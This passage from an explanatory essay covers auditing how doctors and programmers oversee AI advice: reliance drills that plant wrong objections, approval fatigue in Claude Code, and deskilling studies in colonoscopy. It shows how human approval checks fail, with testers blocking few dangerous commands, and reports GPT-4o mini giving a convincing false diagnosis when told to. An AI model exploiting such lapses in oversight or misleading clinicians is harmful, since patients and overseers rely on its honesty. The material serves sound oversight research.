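The hospital should also report each rate as a share of the cases where that error was possible. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But they had the chance to do so in only 48 decisions, which makes the rate 35%. Rosbach and colleagues mention earlier medical studies in which wrong advice overturned right judgements at rates of 6% to 11%. Such a figure can rise because doctors defer more or because the advice gets worse.

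Response times help to identify objections that nobody read. A doctor who closes an unfamiliar 40-word objection after one second has not weighed it. But if she leaves it open for a minute, she may have been talking to the patient rather than thinking about it.

### How many cases an audit needs

Cases where the assistant is wrong and the doctor is right are the hardest to collect. A hospital needs roughly 100 of them to estimate RSR to within about 10 percentage points either way. In the dermatology study, these cases made up 6.5% of decisions, so finding 100 would take about 1,500 decisions.

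Testing for rubber-stamping means comparing how often doctors accept the assistant's right objections and its wrong ones, which requires enough of both. If doctors accept 90% of right objections and 70% of wrong ones, about 60 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they accept 90% and 80%, the same chance would require about 200 of each. If one in ten of the assistant's objections is wrong, finding 200 wrong ones means reviewing about 2,000 objections. These figures are minimums because they assume that every decision is independent, and decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

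The samples are far too small to grade individual doctors. A doctor who rejects seven of ten wrong objections might, in the long run, reject anywhere from 35% to 93% of them. The better the assistant, the longer a hospital must wait for errors the assistant makes on its own, which is the main reason to plant some.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes reliance drills, in which an investigator deliberately makes an AI's advice worse to see whether people follow it on problems they would solve better alone. The closest existing practice is sending fake scam emails, which companies do to test their own staff.

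The investigator can edit the AI's answers by hand or instruct the model to mislead. One example question describes a patient whose second heart sound is widely split, a sign of a hole between the heart's upper chambers. GPT-4o mini usually answers this correctly. When told to give a convincing false answer, it answered that the patient had a narrowed aortic valve and gave a plausible explanation.

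Before a drill, the investigator decides what kind of error to plant and assesses the risk. Afterwards, they check whether anyone was harmed and debrief the participants. Hunter and colleagues would respond to a failure first with a warning, then with training, and would redesign the work if many people failed.

Their proposal needs two changes to test whether people weigh objections. They suggest passing a medical student who reports every planted mistake and flagging one who misses any. But a student who rejects everything the AI proposes would also pass, so a drill should mix right and wrong objections to measure RAIR as well as RSR. The pass mark is also too strict for a drill with many mistakes, because a student who catches 90% of mistakes has only a 35% chance of catching ten out of ten.

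A doctor who knows less than the assistant may miss a pharmacological error that she could not have recognised on her own. She isn't overreliant by Hunter and colleagues' definition, since she would not have done better alone. The hospital should therefore first give similar doctors the same cases without the assistant, to find out which errors they can catch. For the ibuprofen, it could plant an objection that cites failing kidneys when the chart contains a normal test from last week, which any doctor could catch by checking the chart. Errors the doctors can't recognise are still worth planting, because they show how exposed patients would be if the assistant made them, but the remedy would be a pharmacist's review rather than more vigilance.

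Hunter and colleagues note that an unannounced drill during ordinary work shows how people really behave, but could coincide with an emergency. They suggest that a manager could choose a quiet moment, or that doctors could be allowed to suspend drills. In some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a training environment.

The same restriction should apply to prescribing. A planted objection could lead a doctor to withhold a drug that a real patient needs, and the patient has not agreed to that risk. Past cases and simulated patients avoid this problem, but doctors in a simulation may be more alert than usual. If half of the objections in a drill are wrong, the doctors will soon become suspicious, and the results will overstate how well they resist the rare wrong objection in the clinic. Planting fewer errors makes the drill more realistic but requires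 more cases.

Drills can also harm the people who take part. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice afterwards, or turn to AI systems that nobody monitors. Doctors should know that their hospital runs drills, even if they don't know which cases are drills. The hospital should use the results to improve the assistant and the way people work with it. Disciplining a doctor over a handful of cases would be unfair, and so few cases are weak statistical evidence.

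The audit creates obligations even in the parts that plant nothing. If a reviewer finds that a doctor rejected a correct objection last week, the patient may still be taking the dangerous drug, so someone has to act on the finding at once. The hospital can wait to show the doctor an objection until she has recorded her answer, but it should not hide a serious warning to see what she would do without it.

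### Approval rates for coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents make a similar decision many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. The user judges an action the agent proposes rather than an objection to the user's own plan, but can likewise approve it without weighing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

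Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% approval rate is consistent with approval fatigue but can't prove it, and Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. One user refuses 30 at random and lets through nine or ten of the dangerous ones. Another refuses all ten, along with 20 that she merely dislikes. Both users have the same 97% approval rate. The rise in the rate from 93% is equally ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or begun asking about different things.

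A test with known dangerous commands is much more informative. According to the software company Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's figures, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The 86% approval rate for dangerous commands is close to the 97% rate for requests in general, which suggests that people hardly told them apart. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from testers and the other from ordinary users, who may take more care with their own files. The decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue, but people who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. To compare the testers with the classifier fairly, we would also need to know how many safe commands each blocked. Anthropic used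 the figures to explain why it made automatic approval the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully. That may be true, since a plan is easier to judge than an isolated command. But a rejection rate has the same defect as an approval rate. Users may reject plans because many are poor, or because reading one makes them realise they want something else.

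Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped answering approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. A company that looked only at the remaining requests would miss the sessions with the least human checking.

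### Whether doctors lose the skill to judge

A single audit can't show whether doctors are getting worse at the task itself. Suppose a doctor's RSR stays at 65% for years while her first answers become less accurate. She will be right less often when the assistant is wrong, so she will catch fewer of its errors. The hospital therefore needs to track the accuracy of her first answers as well as her RSR.

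The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to spot these growths. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

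Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to direct their attention, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says a heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. He also questions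 whether someone with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

The results with the AI switched on give some support to these doubts. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. If doctors had only become worse at working without the AI, we would expect the rate with it to match or exceed the original. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both rates. A habit of looking less carefully could also have lowered both, if it carried over to examinations with the AI.

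van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong, and they recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to give definitive conclusions.

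A later trial did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after, but the before and after rates were almost the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

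The Norwegian trial planned its before-and-after comparison in advance, while the Polish study had to reconstruct one from records, but the trial used a different AI system and a different measure. By the usual formula, detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes about 1,380 examinations in each phase, and the trial reached that number only with both groups of doctors combined. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern but don't establish that it happens.

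### Keeping up unaided practice

Pilots already practise for the loss of automation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by clinicians and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, recommends that medicine do the same. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. The European Union also requires simulator training, which according to the paper amounts to 48 hours every three years.

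The group proposes that clinicians do a minimum amount of practice without AI, and their results would give a baseline for detecting a decline in skill. It also suggests "surprise breaks" from AI and simulations in which the AI fails. Trainees might have to show basic competence before they get access to the tools, since someone who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill.

Ong and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often clinicians and the AI agree, to detect overreliance. Like any acceptance rate, this is hard to interpret on its own, because agreement rises when clinicians defer more and also when they or the AI become more accurate. It becomes useful when the hospital knows how accurate clinicians are without the AI and reviews a sample of the cases where clinicians and the AI agree.

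The paper argues for the proposal by analogy with aviation and does not test how much practice would be enough. If the assistant is better than the doctor, the patients she sees without it may get worse care. A hospital can reduce that risk by having the assistant hold back its objection until the doctor has committed to a decision. The patient still benefits from the assistant, and the hospital gets a record of what the doctor can do alone.

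But she may try less hard if she knows that an objection will follow, so some practice should take place without the assistant. This is safest with simulated patients and past cases. A hospital would also have to decide which skills to keep up. The family doctor may not need to memorise every drug interaction, but she does need to be able to take a medication history, read a kidney test and notice when an objection does not fit her patient.
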